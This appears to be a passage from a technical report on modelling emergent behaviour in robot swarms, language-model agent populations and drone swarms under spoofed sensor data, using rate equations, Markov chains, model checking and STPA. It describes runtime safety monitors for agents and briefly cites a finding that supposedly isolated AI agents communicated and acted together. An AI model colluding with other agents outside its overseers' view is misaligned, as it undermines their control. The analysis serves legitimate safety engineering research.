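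Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this recipe to robots that collect pucks. With N robots in all, of which Nₛ are searching, Nₕ are carrying pucks home and Nₐ have interrupted their search to avoid another robot, the equation for the searchers is

dNₛ/dt = −aMNₛ − bNₛ(Nₛ + N) + Nₕ/τₕ + Nₐ/τₐ

Here M is the number of pucks still in the arena, a is the rate at which a robot finds any given puck, and b is the rate at which it meets any given robot. The last two terms represent the robots that resume searching after an average of τₕ seconds on the way home or τₐ seconds of avoiding. *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) explains the sum in brackets by noting that when two searching robots meet, both stop searching, whereas a meeting with any other robot interrupts only one search.

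This step, known as the mean-field approximation, treats the average of a product as the product of the averages. Suppose two robots are searching half the time and ten the other half, for an average of six. Two robots form one pair that could collide and ten form 45, so the average is 23 pairs, whereas six robots form only 15. The approximation is therefore good only when the counts stay close to their averages.

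### Where the interaction enters

The term with b is the only one in the equation that represents direct interaction between searching robots. If an analyst deletes it and treats every other probability as a constant, each robot behaves as if it were alone. The expected number of robots in an activity is then N times the probability for one robot, so the analyst could learn everything about the group by testing a single robot, and the group would have no emergent behaviour by the definition used here.

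Winfield's energy formula shows what the deletion can cost. A foraging robot uses A units of energy per second and a resting one uses B. Each object is worth C units, and a robot needs t seconds to retrieve one. With x of N robots foraging, the swarm gains

E = (C/t − (A − B))x − BN

units per second. If t is constant, E is a straight line in x, and the best policy is to send out either every robot or none. But crowding makes t grow with x. Suppose that A = 6, B = 1, C = 2,000, there are ten robots, and retrieving an object takes 100 + 20x seconds:

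| Robots foraging | Time per object | Energy gained per second | Prediction from one robot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 s | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 200 s | 15.0 | 48.3 |
| 10 | 300 s | 6.7 | 106.7 |

The best policy is to send out five of the ten robots and let the other five rest. An engineer who had timed only a single robot would send out all ten and expect them to bring in sixteen times as much energy as they actually do.

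### Eight robots and the best time to rest

Liu, Winfield and Sa, in *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems*, compared such equations with a simulator that models each robot's sensors and movements. In the simulation, eight robots foraged for 20,000 seconds in a circular arena with the nest in the middle and food growing in a ring around it. For the model, they used the geometry of the arena to estimate the chances that a robot would find food, lose it to another robot or have to avoid another robot.

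They then varied how long each robot rests between trips, from 0 to 200 seconds. Longer rests leave fewer robots in the arena, which reduces both collisions and searching. The model's predictions of the swarm's final energy closely matched the simulator's results at each resting time, and Winfield puts the best resting time at about 160 seconds. This is a useful kind of sensitivity analysis because it shows how a design parameter affects the group across the parameter's whole range. The match is weaker from moment to moment, because the predicted number of robots in each activity soon settles at a constant value while the simulated number keeps oscillating around it.

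Liu and colleagues also let the robots adapt. A robot shortens its rests after finding food and lengthens them after failures or collisions, and it also takes its teammates' results into account. Two resting robots may therefore rest for different lengths of time, so they are no longer interchangeable, as the counting chain requires. The model groups robots by when they started to rest and whether they had brought back food, which makes the robots within each group interchangeable again.

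The adaptive model's predictions of the swarm's energy matched ten simulated runs at each of five food growth rates well, though less closely when food was scarcest. This may be because each find matters more when finds are rare, so averages describe a single run less well. Liu and Winfield (2010) later used a genetic algorithm to search for good settings of the adaptation rules in *Modeling and optimization of adaptive foraging in swarm robotic systems*. Such a search needs many trials, which are much more practical to run with equations than with a detailed simulator.

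These comparisons use simulated robots in an arena whose symmetry suits the model. They show that the equations capture the simulated group's behaviour, but real robots might behave differently.

### What the model checker checked

Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, analysed a counting model of the same foraging robots with PRISM, the model checker that the taxiway studies used. They wanted results that cover every possible run of the model. Their robots search, grab, deposit, rest or go home empty-handed, but the model leaves out avoidance.

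| Property | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 2,000 seconds on, the swarm never has less energy than it started with | 100 to 500 robots; chance of finding food per step from 0 to 1 | 0.59 |
| Energy passes 3 million units and is above that level at the end | 100 to 500 robots; food becoming scarcer | 0.31 |
| After 2,000 seconds, at least ten robots are always searching | 100 to 200 robots; willingness to leave the nest depends on recent success | 0.99 |

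The figure of 0.59 seems to be the share of settings for which the swarm keeps its energy up, not the chance that a given swarm does so, because the equations round the expected numbers to whole robots and contain no randomness of their own. A designer who already knows how plentiful the food is would get a yes or no. Konur and colleagues regard the result as confirming their simulations, in which the swarm gained energy when the chance of finding food was above 0.5. If all settings count equally, 0.59 implies a threshold nearer to 0.41, so the match is only rough.

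In the models behind the first two rows, the robots don't affect one another. The chances of finding food and of losing it to another robot are the same whether there are 100 robots or 500, so these models can't be used to tell that a swarm is too big. In the model behind the last row, the robots do affect one another, because resting robots are more likely to go out when others have recently returned with food.

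Dixon, in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, lists further scenarios that the group checked, including one in which the chance of finding food depends on how many robots are foraging. With the settings from the original foraging study, the results were similar to those of that study. Dixon adds that the model could include avoidance by attaching an avoiding state to every activity except resting. This would be worth doing because crowding is the main reason to model the group instead of a single robot.

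Checking every run of this model is also a weaker guarantee than it appears, because the model replaces the individual robots with rounded averages. An unlucky sequence of events among real robots may not match any run that PRISM examined.

### Four robots holding four sticks

Equations for average behaviour are harder to rely on when a swarm is small. Lerman and colleagues report encouraging evidence from other researchers, including close agreement between exact and averaged models of ants for groups as small as ten. They also expect large departures from the average to be unlikely when robots act fairly independently. But one unlucky sequence of events may be enough to leave a small group permanently stuck.

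In experiments on cooperation by Ijspeert and colleagues, two to six small robots had to pull four sticks out of holes. Each stick was too long for one robot to pull out alone, so the robot that found it lifted it halfway and waited for a second robot to finish. Real robots, a detailed simulator and a simpler probabilistic simulation gave very similar results. If there were fewer robots than sticks and each robot waited too long, work stopped because every robot ended up holding a stick and none was free to help. This is an emergent failure in which every robot follows its program correctly.

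Lerman and colleagues' rate equations reproduce the halt when robots are scarce. When robots and sticks are equal in number, however, the equations can be badly wrong. If robots never let go without help, the long-run share of robots that are searching is, according to the equations,

1 − 1/(1.35r)

where r is the number of robots per stick. (The 1.35 reflects a measurement that a robot is 35 per cent as likely to grip a stick that another robot is holding as a free one.) Four robots and four sticks give 26 per cent, or about one robot always searching. At the published detection rate, the team would pull out about 1.3 sticks a minute for ever.

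A counting chain gives a different answer from the averaged equations. It has five states, for zero to four robots holding sticks, and the state in which all four hold sticks is absorbing. Starting with all four robots searching, the team pulls out two sticks on average and is permanently stuck after about a minute and a half. With 100 robots and 100 sticks, the same chain predicts that the team will pull out about eight trillion sticks before it gets stuck, so the averaged equations are right for all practical purposes. An engineer should therefore keep the counting chain for a small team, where it is small enough to solve exactly.

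### Crowds near the nest

Both the counting chain and the averaged equations assume good mixing, meaning that any robot is equally likely to meet any other. This is reasonable while robots wander at random, but they don't wander on the way home. If half the robots are in the tenth of the arena nearest the nest and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine tenths, robots will meet 2.8 times as often as they would if all were spread evenly, though the counts of searching and homing robots could be the same in both cases.

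In the puck-collecting model, the nest was at the edge of the arena, and Lerman and colleagues accounted for crowding there by doubling the encounter rate for robots returning home. By their formula, a trip home takes 16 seconds without interference and 54 seconds in a group of ten if each avoidance takes 3 seconds. They also had to increase the avoidance time with group size, because crowded robots in their simulations dodged several times in a row. With these adjustments, the model agreed well with simulations of one to ten robots. But the adjustments were based partly on observing the crowd, so the model did not predict the crowding from one robot's program alone.

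The position of the nest can even change how the time to finish the job varies with the number of robots, N. Sugawara and colleagues put the nest in the centre, where there was less crowding, and found that the time fell in proportion to 1/N when the robots did not communicate. Lerman and colleagues found that the time fell up to a certain group size and then rose.

Safety may depend on position itself. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, study five robots that fetch items in a public cloakroom. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around it. An average of 0.5 robots in the amber zone does not show whether the robots kept to this limit, since one robot could be there half the time or two could be there a quarter of the time.

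They therefore record positions in simulations, convert them into zones and use the data to fill in a Markov model for PRISM. They also test the system with real robots. The simulation data provide the missing information but limit what the model can predict. Its probabilities are averages over runs of one layout with five robots, so changing the layout or team size would require new simulations. The averaging also discards any tendency of robots to enter the amber zone together, unless the model counts joint visits separately.

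### Models that keep the positions

Some models replace the number of robots in each activity with their density at each point of the arena. *Probabilistic Modeling of Swarming Systems* (Correll and Hamann, 2015) covers both kinds, and *An Analytical and Spatial Model of Foraging in a Swarm of Robots* (Hamann and Wörn, 2007) applies a spatial model to foraging. *Efficient quantitative assessment of robot swarms* (2022) derives density equations from the rules by which individual e-puck robots run, stop and bounce off one another. Such equations can represent a crowd at the nest, but a density is an average, so it does not give the chance that two particular robots block a doorway at the same moment.

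Dixon also describes a model that tracks the exact positions of robots in a swarm that is meant to use radio to stay together. The robots move on a small grid, and state explosion limited the group to a few of them. An ordinary model checker still found sequences in which the swarm splits because a single robot was the only link between two parts, a flaw researchers already knew about. Some of these sequences do not depend on the grid's size, so the same split can happen in a larger arena.

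Statistical model checking avoids the limit on size by giving up the exhaustive search. A program runs a detailed simulation many times, checks in each run whether the property holds, and estimates its probability from the share of successes. Dixon mentions that Herd and colleagues have applied it to swarms. The number of runs needed to be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ is at most

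ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 simulation runs, regardless of the swarm's size. The simulation can keep positions, clusters and timers. Rare events are difficult because it takes about three million runs without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that a violation's probability is below one in a million.

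The cloakroom study shows how hard it is to combine realism with enough runs. Abeywickrama and colleagues ran their simple simulator 1,000 times and their realistic one ten times. If no robot entered the red zone in 1,000 runs, the true chance per run could be 0.3 per cent, but if none did in ten runs, it could be 26 per cent. But the simple simulator assumes that robots recognise every object correctly, and it removes items as soon as they are delivered. In the realistic simulator, delivered items stay on the floor, where they could get in the robots' way.

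## Language-model agents that settle on shared conventions

All the foraging robots run the same short program, so an engineer can write down their transition probabilities or at least measure them. A language-model agent chooses its next action by running a large neural network on a text prompt, and nobody can tell from the network alone how a hundred such agents will behave together. But for one simple group behaviour, agreeing on a name, researchers have modelled the agents with tables and equations much like those for the robots.

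### Twenty-four agents and a list of names

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of agents play a naming game. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent sees its own last five rounds in its prompt but isn't told that it belongs to a group, so nothing rewards agreement beyond the pair.

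All the agents in a group run on the same model. The researchers tested four models: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of 24 agents converged on one letter with every model, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so by about the fifteenth round. A round is long enough for each agent to play at least once on average. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also converged.

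Since the letters are interchangeable, each should win equally often. To see whether this was so, the researchers cut the list to two names, Q and M, and compared the first choices of single agents with the outcomes for whole groups:

| Model | First choices of M by single agents | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
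| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the percentages differs significantly from 50%, yet M won almost every time with the three Llama models. The evidence for Claude is weaker than the paper suggests, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve.

The bias appears once the agents have memories. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always keep a name that has just worked and switch to their partner's name after a failure. In the second round, the two names are still about equally common. In the third, an agent that played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, returns to M with a probability of 0.85. An agent with the reverse history returns to Q with a probability of only 0.45. Across the most likely memories, M's share rises to 56 per cent, and each additional agent using M makes the next success with M more likely.

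Testing one agent with an empty memory therefore misses the bias. Testing it with every possible memory would reveal the asymmetry, but might not predict which convention a group will settle on. If all one-round memories were equally common, Llama 3.1 agents would choose Q slightly more often, yet their groups always settle on M. The result also depends on which memories arise during play, and finding that out requires a simulation. This is close to what Bedau means by weak emergence.

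### A random walk between two names

A small Markov chain can show how a slight preference grows in a group. The state is the number of agents, out of N, that use name A. Each time the number changes, it rises by one with probability 0.525 and falls by one with probability 0.475. The chain stops when everyone uses A or nobody does. This is the gambler's ruin problem, with the agents using A in place of the gambler's coins.

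Let h(i) be the probability that A wins when i agents use it. After one change, the number is either i + 1 or i − 1, so

h(i) = 0.525 h(i + 1) + 0.475 h(i − 1)

Rearranging gives

h(i + 1) − h(i) = r × [h(i) − h(i − 1)], where r = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.905

Each increase in h is therefore 0.905 times the one before it. Adding up this geometric series, with h(0) = 0 and h(N) = 1, gives

h(i) = (1 − rⁱ) / (1 − rᴺ)

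If half the agents start with A, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + r^(N/2)):

| Agents | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 24 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The odds in favour of A are 1.105 to 1 for a single change, and they multiply by 1.105 for each further agent that would have to switch to B. The odds are 3.3 to 1 in a group of 24 agents and about 149 to 1 in a group of 100.

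Real groups follow the same pattern. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied four models using pairs of words such as "her" and "his". With GPT-4o and one such pair, the stronger word won 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of runs as the group grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

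For one pair of words, a single Llama 3.1 agent tended to choose one word, but groups of six or more tended to choose the other. A developer who tested only up to five agents would have predicted the wrong result for a larger deployment.

Flint and colleagues simulated thousands of agents by replacing the language model with a table of its word probabilities. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 memories. The researchers gave the model each memory, recorded its probability of choosing each word, and had the simulated agents choose words according to those probabilities.

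The joint chain for 24 such agents has about 10⁷⁵ states. A counting abstraction, which worked for ten foraging robots, still leaves more than 10⁵¹. For large groups, they therefore used averaged equations. With xₖ for the share of agents that have memory k,

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

where the sum runs over all pairs of memories and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting one with memory j. Above a certain group size, the simulations agreed with these equations.

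The gambler's-ruin chain is much cruder. Its bias is an input, whereas in the experiment the bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. Only one agent changes at a time in the chain, but a failed match in the experiment can make both agents switch. More importantly, the chain has the same drift towards A in every state, so it has no tipping point, unlike many of the real groups. In a chain of 1,000 agents, A would almost certainly win even if only 100 used it at the start. In the experiment, a name that most agents already use tends to attract the rest, so the weaker name can survive once it is established.

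### How many agents it takes to change a name

Flint Ashery and colleagues measured these tipping points by starting each group in full agreement and adding a committed minority, meaning agents that always use the other name whatever happens. The table gives the smallest minority that converted the whole group:

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
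| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q with no committed agents. Claude groups needed a committed minority of the same size in both directions, which fits the weak evidence for any preference among them. The models are hard to compare because the Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds instead of five, and each of their figures comes from three runs instead of ten. The thresholds also depend on the time allowed for the change, which was generally 30 rounds.

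An older theoretical model has a much clearer threshold. Each agent knows one or both of two names, and a speaker says a name it knows. If the listener also knows that name, both agents drop any other name. Otherwise, the listener adds it. Xie and colleagues showed in 2011 that a committed minority of about 10 per cent quickly converts everyone else. *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014) gives the threshold as 9.79 per cent when any agent can meet any other. Below it, the time to convert the group grows exponentially with group size, so a small group may still be converted by chance.

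For a very large group, the rules lead to two equations. Let p be the share of agents committed to A, and let a, b and m be the shares of the others that know only A, only B, or both:

da/dt = −ab + m² + am + 1.5pm

db/dt = −ab + m² + bm − pb

If everyone except the committed agents starts with B, solving for the point where nothing changes any more gives:

| Committed to A | Know only B in the long run (share of whole group) |
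|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 8% | 79% |
| 9% | 74% |
| 9.7% | 68% |
| 10% | 0% |

At 5 per cent, the local derivative is about −2.7, so each extra percentage point of committed agents lowers the share that know only B by about 2.7 points. Extrapolating to 10 per cent predicts that 75 per cent will still know only B, when none will. At 12 per cent, the derivative is zero because every agent ends up with A whether the minority is 11 or 13 per cent, so an analyst who starts there can wrongly conclude that the size of the minority does not matter. The derivative becomes large enough to serve as a warning only very close to the threshold.

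The 10 per cent figure is specific to this model. Baronchelli's review, *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), gives a range of 10 to 40 per cent when some agents are more committed than others. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which 194 people in ten groups first agreed on a name and then met bots that promoted another. The bots made up 15 to 35 per cent of a group, and Flint Ashery and colleagues put the threshold at about 25 per cent. With language models, the threshold ranges from zero to two thirds. An engineer would have to measure it for each system and probably again after each model update.

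### Choosing a sensitivity method

A global analysis would cover both sides of a threshold, but it can still hide where the threshold is. *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?* (ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg, 2016) compared three methods on a simulation of agents that roam, reproduce and harvest a renewable resource. Two divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The third, extended one-at-a-time analysis, changes a single input in many steps over a wide range while the others stay fixed.

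Each method gave useful but incomplete information. Ten Broeke and colleagues recommend starting with the extended one-at-a-time method because it helps uncover the patterns a model produces and the mechanisms behind them.

The naming game supports this advice. If the committed share varies between 0 and 20 per cent, a variance-based method would correctly show that this input matters a great deal, but its single-number result would look much the same for a steady decline as for a sudden collapse. Plotting the outcome at every percentage point would show the collapse between 9 and 10 per cent. Flint and colleagues took a similar approach to group size, which is how they found that the preferred word can change at six agents.

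A weakness of this method is that the tipping point may depend on the inputs held fixed. In the Llama 3 groups, an analyst who varied the size of the minority while the group held Q would find a tipping point at one agent in 48, but the plot would not show that it takes six when the group holds M. The obvious remedy is to repeat the plot for several settings of the other inputs, though the number of runs multiplies quickly. *'One size does not fit all'* (2020) argues that the choice of method should depend on the model's purpose. For a safety assessment, finding the tipping point is usually more important than ranking the inputs.

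### A Markov chain too large to write down

The table of 1,365 memories works because the rest of the agents' prompts stays essentially the same. In principle, the approach extends to any language model. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window is equivalent to a finite Markov chain.

The state is the text in the window. At each step, the model draws the next token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution that depends only on that text. It adds the token to the end and, if the window is full, drops the oldest one. The chain is memoryless because the state contains all of the model's input.

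With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model of this size and wrote out its whole transition table. With 50,000 tokens and a short window of 1,000, the number of full windows alone is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, has about 10^9,632 possible transitions between states. By comparison, its training data contained 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, and the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. No computer could list all these transitions, and no set of tests could cover more than a vanishingly small fraction of them.

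Most of these sequences are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful states by allowing any token in the first position but, in each later position, only the much smaller number that could sensibly come next. But even if only two tokens could follow each time, a window of 1,000 tokens would leave more than 10^305 states.

Zekri and colleagues use the equivalence to prove that a model left to generate text indefinitely approaches a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the prompt. This is of little help to a safety assessor, because the prompt usually matters a great deal for as long as a task lasts. The chain also describes only the model. An agent that can write to a file and read it a day later has part of its state outside the context window, as does an agent that exchanges messages with others.

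### Small chains learned from logs

A practical alternative is to ignore the text and model only what agents do. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from 30 recorded runs of each task. In one example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on. The state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Counting moves between states gives the probabilities. For example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, so the estimated probability is 17 per cent.

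While the agent works, a monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that it will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the task. In simulated household tasks with a threshold of 0.9, the results were:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop | 2.6% | 10.4% |

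The warning seems the better option, since stopping also prevents most of the useful work. These results come from far fewer runs than a formal guarantee would need. To be 95 per cent confident that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, Wang and colleagues would need between 530 and 100,000 runs per household task. They point out that even then, the guarantee would not cover errors caused by badly chosen states.

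In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) choose the states automatically. They take logs from twelve public data sets, in which agents fix software, browse the web or serve customers, and assign one state to each kind of action. The models have only 7 to 43 states and take a fraction of a second to build. Features calculated from them predict quite well whether a run has failed. On the data set where prediction works best, a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one 94 per cent of the time.

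Spotting failure during a run is harder. For one software agent, a simple monitor based on the model scored 0.904 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84 per cent of the runs failed.

To stay this small, the model drops what the messages say and keeps only the last action. Suppose that half of an agent's runs ask for approval, read a file and leave it alone, while the other half read the file without approval and delete it. Both kinds of run pass through the state "read file", after which the chain gives deletion a probability of one half, whether or not the agent asked for approval. It therefore predicts unapproved deletion in a quarter of runs, when the true share is a half. Cho and colleagues state that their method recovers which actions follow which, but not the process that generated them.

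A statistical test can detect some of this missing memory. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a chain with two absorbing states, success and failure, and compares it with a chain whose next step also depends on the previous state. On 15 sets of simulated runs in which the previous state mattered, this comparison rejected the simpler chain every time. A check on how long successful runs took never rejected it, so a chain can reproduce overall timing well and still be wrong about the steps. The comparison adds only one step of history, though, and might miss the effect of an approval given ten actions earlier. The paper leaves validation on raw agent logs to future work.

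It also shows how repeated runs can mislead if they share a hidden condition. If an agent succeeds in 72 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, at least one of five attempts at a task will succeed 99.8 per cent of the time. But if the agent always succeeds at 72 per cent of tasks and always fails at the rest, five attempts are no better than one. Adding copies of the agent would then not help, just as adding a third identical sensor to a pair does not protect against a common cause of failure.

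Agents that influence one another create a further problem, because a chain learned from one agent's logs treats the others as a fixed environment. In the naming game, using logs from small groups of Llama 3.1 agents could lead to predicting the wrong word for larger groups. Even separating agents may not make them independent. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together.

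## A drone swarm given false data: finding hazards that no one has listed

Every quantitative method in the earlier cases requires the analyst to list the unwanted events or the states first, so it can't cover one that nobody has thought of. For example, a model that treats software agents as isolated has no state in which two of them exchange messages, and an analyst would add one only after suspecting that they might. Engineers draw up these lists using other methods, known as hazard identification, while a system is still being designed.

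Kaloudi and Li, in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, compared four methods in 2021 using a swarm of drones that receives false sensor data. The false data give a drone a wrong estimate of its own state, and the wrong estimate leads to wrong commands. The methods are:

- STPA-SafeSec, a version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) that covers attacks as well as accidents
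- FMVEA, which extends failure mode and effects analysis with ways in which an attacker could misuse each part
- Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each variable
- Aven's unified framework, which combines event and attack trees with an analysis of uncertainty

The International Risk Governance Council had listed twelve factors that make new risks more likely. Kaloudi and Li kept the seven that concern the technical system and rated how well each method deals with them:

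| Factor | STPA-SafeSec | FMVEA | Bayesian network | Unified framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty from missing knowledge | Not at all | Not at all | Thoroughly | Thoroughly |
| Lost safety margins from tight coupling | Thoroughly | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Feedback that amplifies a disturbance | Thoroughly | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Timing | Thoroughly | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
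| Communication | Partly | Partly | Partly | Thoroughly |
| Unevenly shared information, including learning components | Not at all | Not at all | Partly | Partly |
| Malicious acts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

These ratings are qualitative judgements about a hypothetical scenario. Kaloudi and Li based them on the literature and left testing the methods on a specific case to future work. No method did well on both feedback and uncertainty, which supports their suggestion to combine methods. STPA is the natural method to start with because it is the only one of the four they rated highly for interactions.

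### Two drones that each do the right thing

STPA treats accidents as control problems. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the STPA handbook's assumption that unsafe interactions can cause accidents even if no component has failed.

For example, drones A and B fly side by side, 10 metres apart. Each calculates its position from satellite signals and a correction broadcast by a ground station, and sends the result to the other by radio. If the reported gap is not 10 metres, each drone moves to remove half of the difference. An attacker broadcasts a false correction that shifts calculated positions 10 metres west. Drone A, on the western side, accepts it, but drone B has a check that rejects it.

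| | Drone A | Drone B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions at the start | 0 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Reported positions at the start | −10 m | 10 m | 20 m |
| True positions after the manoeuvre | 5 m | 5 m | 0 m |
| Reported positions after the manoeuvre | −5 m | 5 m | 10 m |

The drones collide just as the reported gap becomes correct. Both followed their rule, and B even detected the false correction.

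STPA starts by naming the losses, the outcomes that nobody will accept, such as an injury, a wrecked drone or a failed mission. The analyst then uses these to derive the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Here the hazard is a true gap of less than 3 metres. Losses are much easier to list than causes. Listing a failed mission as a loss also gives the analyst a reason to look for drones that never arrive.

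In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands going one way and feedback the other. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, explains that every controller has a process model, its internal picture of what it controls. Each drone's process model includes the gap to its neighbour. A human operator can order both drones to stop, but the operator's screen shows only the reported positions.

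The third step is to go through the commands and ask when each would be unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the risk of losing control of AI systems, stresses that a command is unsafe only in a particular context. The analyst considers four possibilities:

| Possibility | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary command | A drone does not move away when the true gap is under 3 metres |
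| A controller gives a harmful command | A drone moves closer when the true gap is already 10 metres |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The operator orders a stop only after the drones have come too close |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | A drone keeps moving closer after the gap is back to 10 metres |

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe command would have no effect. In the scenario for the harmful command in the second row, the drones calculate the gap from two positions with different errors.

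The fourth row leads to a scenario without an attacker. Suppose a gust pushes the drones 20 metres apart and the radio link then freezes. One correction by each drone restores the gap to 10 metres. But each still has the other's old position, so both keep closing in, and the gap shrinks to 5 metres and then to 2.5. A sensor that measures the gap directly would help in both scenarios, while a limit on the age of radio messages would help only in this one.

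### The same collision as a fault tree

An analyst who has thought of a false correction might draw this tree:

- Drones A and B collide (AND)
  - An attacker broadcasts a false correction: 0.001 per flight
  - Drone A accepts it: 0.5

The tree has one minimal cut set and gives a probability of 0.0005 per flight, which STPA does not provide. The remedy it suggests, a better check that makes a drone less likely to accept a false correction, can be the wrong one, because the drones collide only if A accepts the correction and B rejects it. If both accept it, their reported positions shift by the same amount and the gap between them stays correct, so the pair drifts 10 metres off course but the drones don't hit each other.

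If both drones have the same check and it works independently in each, the chance of a collision during an attack is:

| Chance that a drone accepts the correction | According to the tree | With both drones' reactions included |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |

Adding a check that works half the time therefore raises the risk of a collision from zero to 25 per cent, although the fault tree shows the risk halving. In a tree with only AND and OR gates, an additional failure can never prevent the top event, but here B's failure to reject the correction prevents the collision. The analyst can add "drone B rejects it" as a third event under the AND gate, but someone has to work through what both drones do to know that it belongs there. STPA gives the analyst a reason to do this.

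### From scenarios to probabilities

Voutzoulidis and Tigkas (2026), in *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, develop the two analyses side by side. Unsafe control actions become intermediate events in the fault tree, and their causes become basic events. For the drones, this gives:

- Drones A and B collide (OR)
  - They move closer when the gap is already right (AND)
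    - An attacker broadcasts a false correction: 0.001
    - Drone A accepts it: 0.5
    - Drone B rejects it: 0.5
  - They keep moving closer for too long (AND)
    - A gust pushes them 20 metres apart: 0.05
    - The radio link freezes before they have closed the gap: 0.001

The branches contribute 0.00025 and 0.00005, for a total of 0.0003 per flight. All five inputs are invented for the example, and real ones would be hard to find. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas, who studied an autonomous freight ship in the North Sea supervised from shore, calculated no probabilities because validated reliability data do not exist for several of the ship's functions. Their five "dominant" accident pathways correspond one to one to the five causal scenarios they started with, so the tree organised the scenarios without ranking them. One scenario is a conflict between the ship and the shore over which has command.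 The tree can include this conflict as a basic event, but someone still has to work out how often it would happen.

Other researchers have converted STPA results into Bayesian networks, which handle shared causes well. Suppose again that one flight in 1,000 meets a false correction and that each drone accepts it with probability 0.5. Without an attack, each drone has a wrong position with probability 0.001. An arrow runs from the attack to each drone's position, and the network gives:

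- One given drone has a wrong position: 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0015
- Both have wrong positions: 0.001 × 0.5² + 0.999 × 0.001² ≈ 0.00025

Treating the two errors as independent would give 0.0015², or about 0.000002, which is too low by a factor of more than 100. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. The chance of an attack is 33 per cent if one given drone has a wrong position and 99.6 per cent if both do.

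Kaloudi and Li give Bayesian networks their lowest rating for tight coupling. This therefore seems harsh, since an arrow can represent a dependence that the analyst knows about. Their low rating for feedback is fairer. The arrows in a basic network must not form a loop, so it cannot represent a drone's movement affecting its neighbour's movement and then its own. Dynamic Bayesian networks avoid this problem by including a separate copy of each variable for every time step. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas add that converting STPA results into a Bayesian network often depends heavily on expert judgement.

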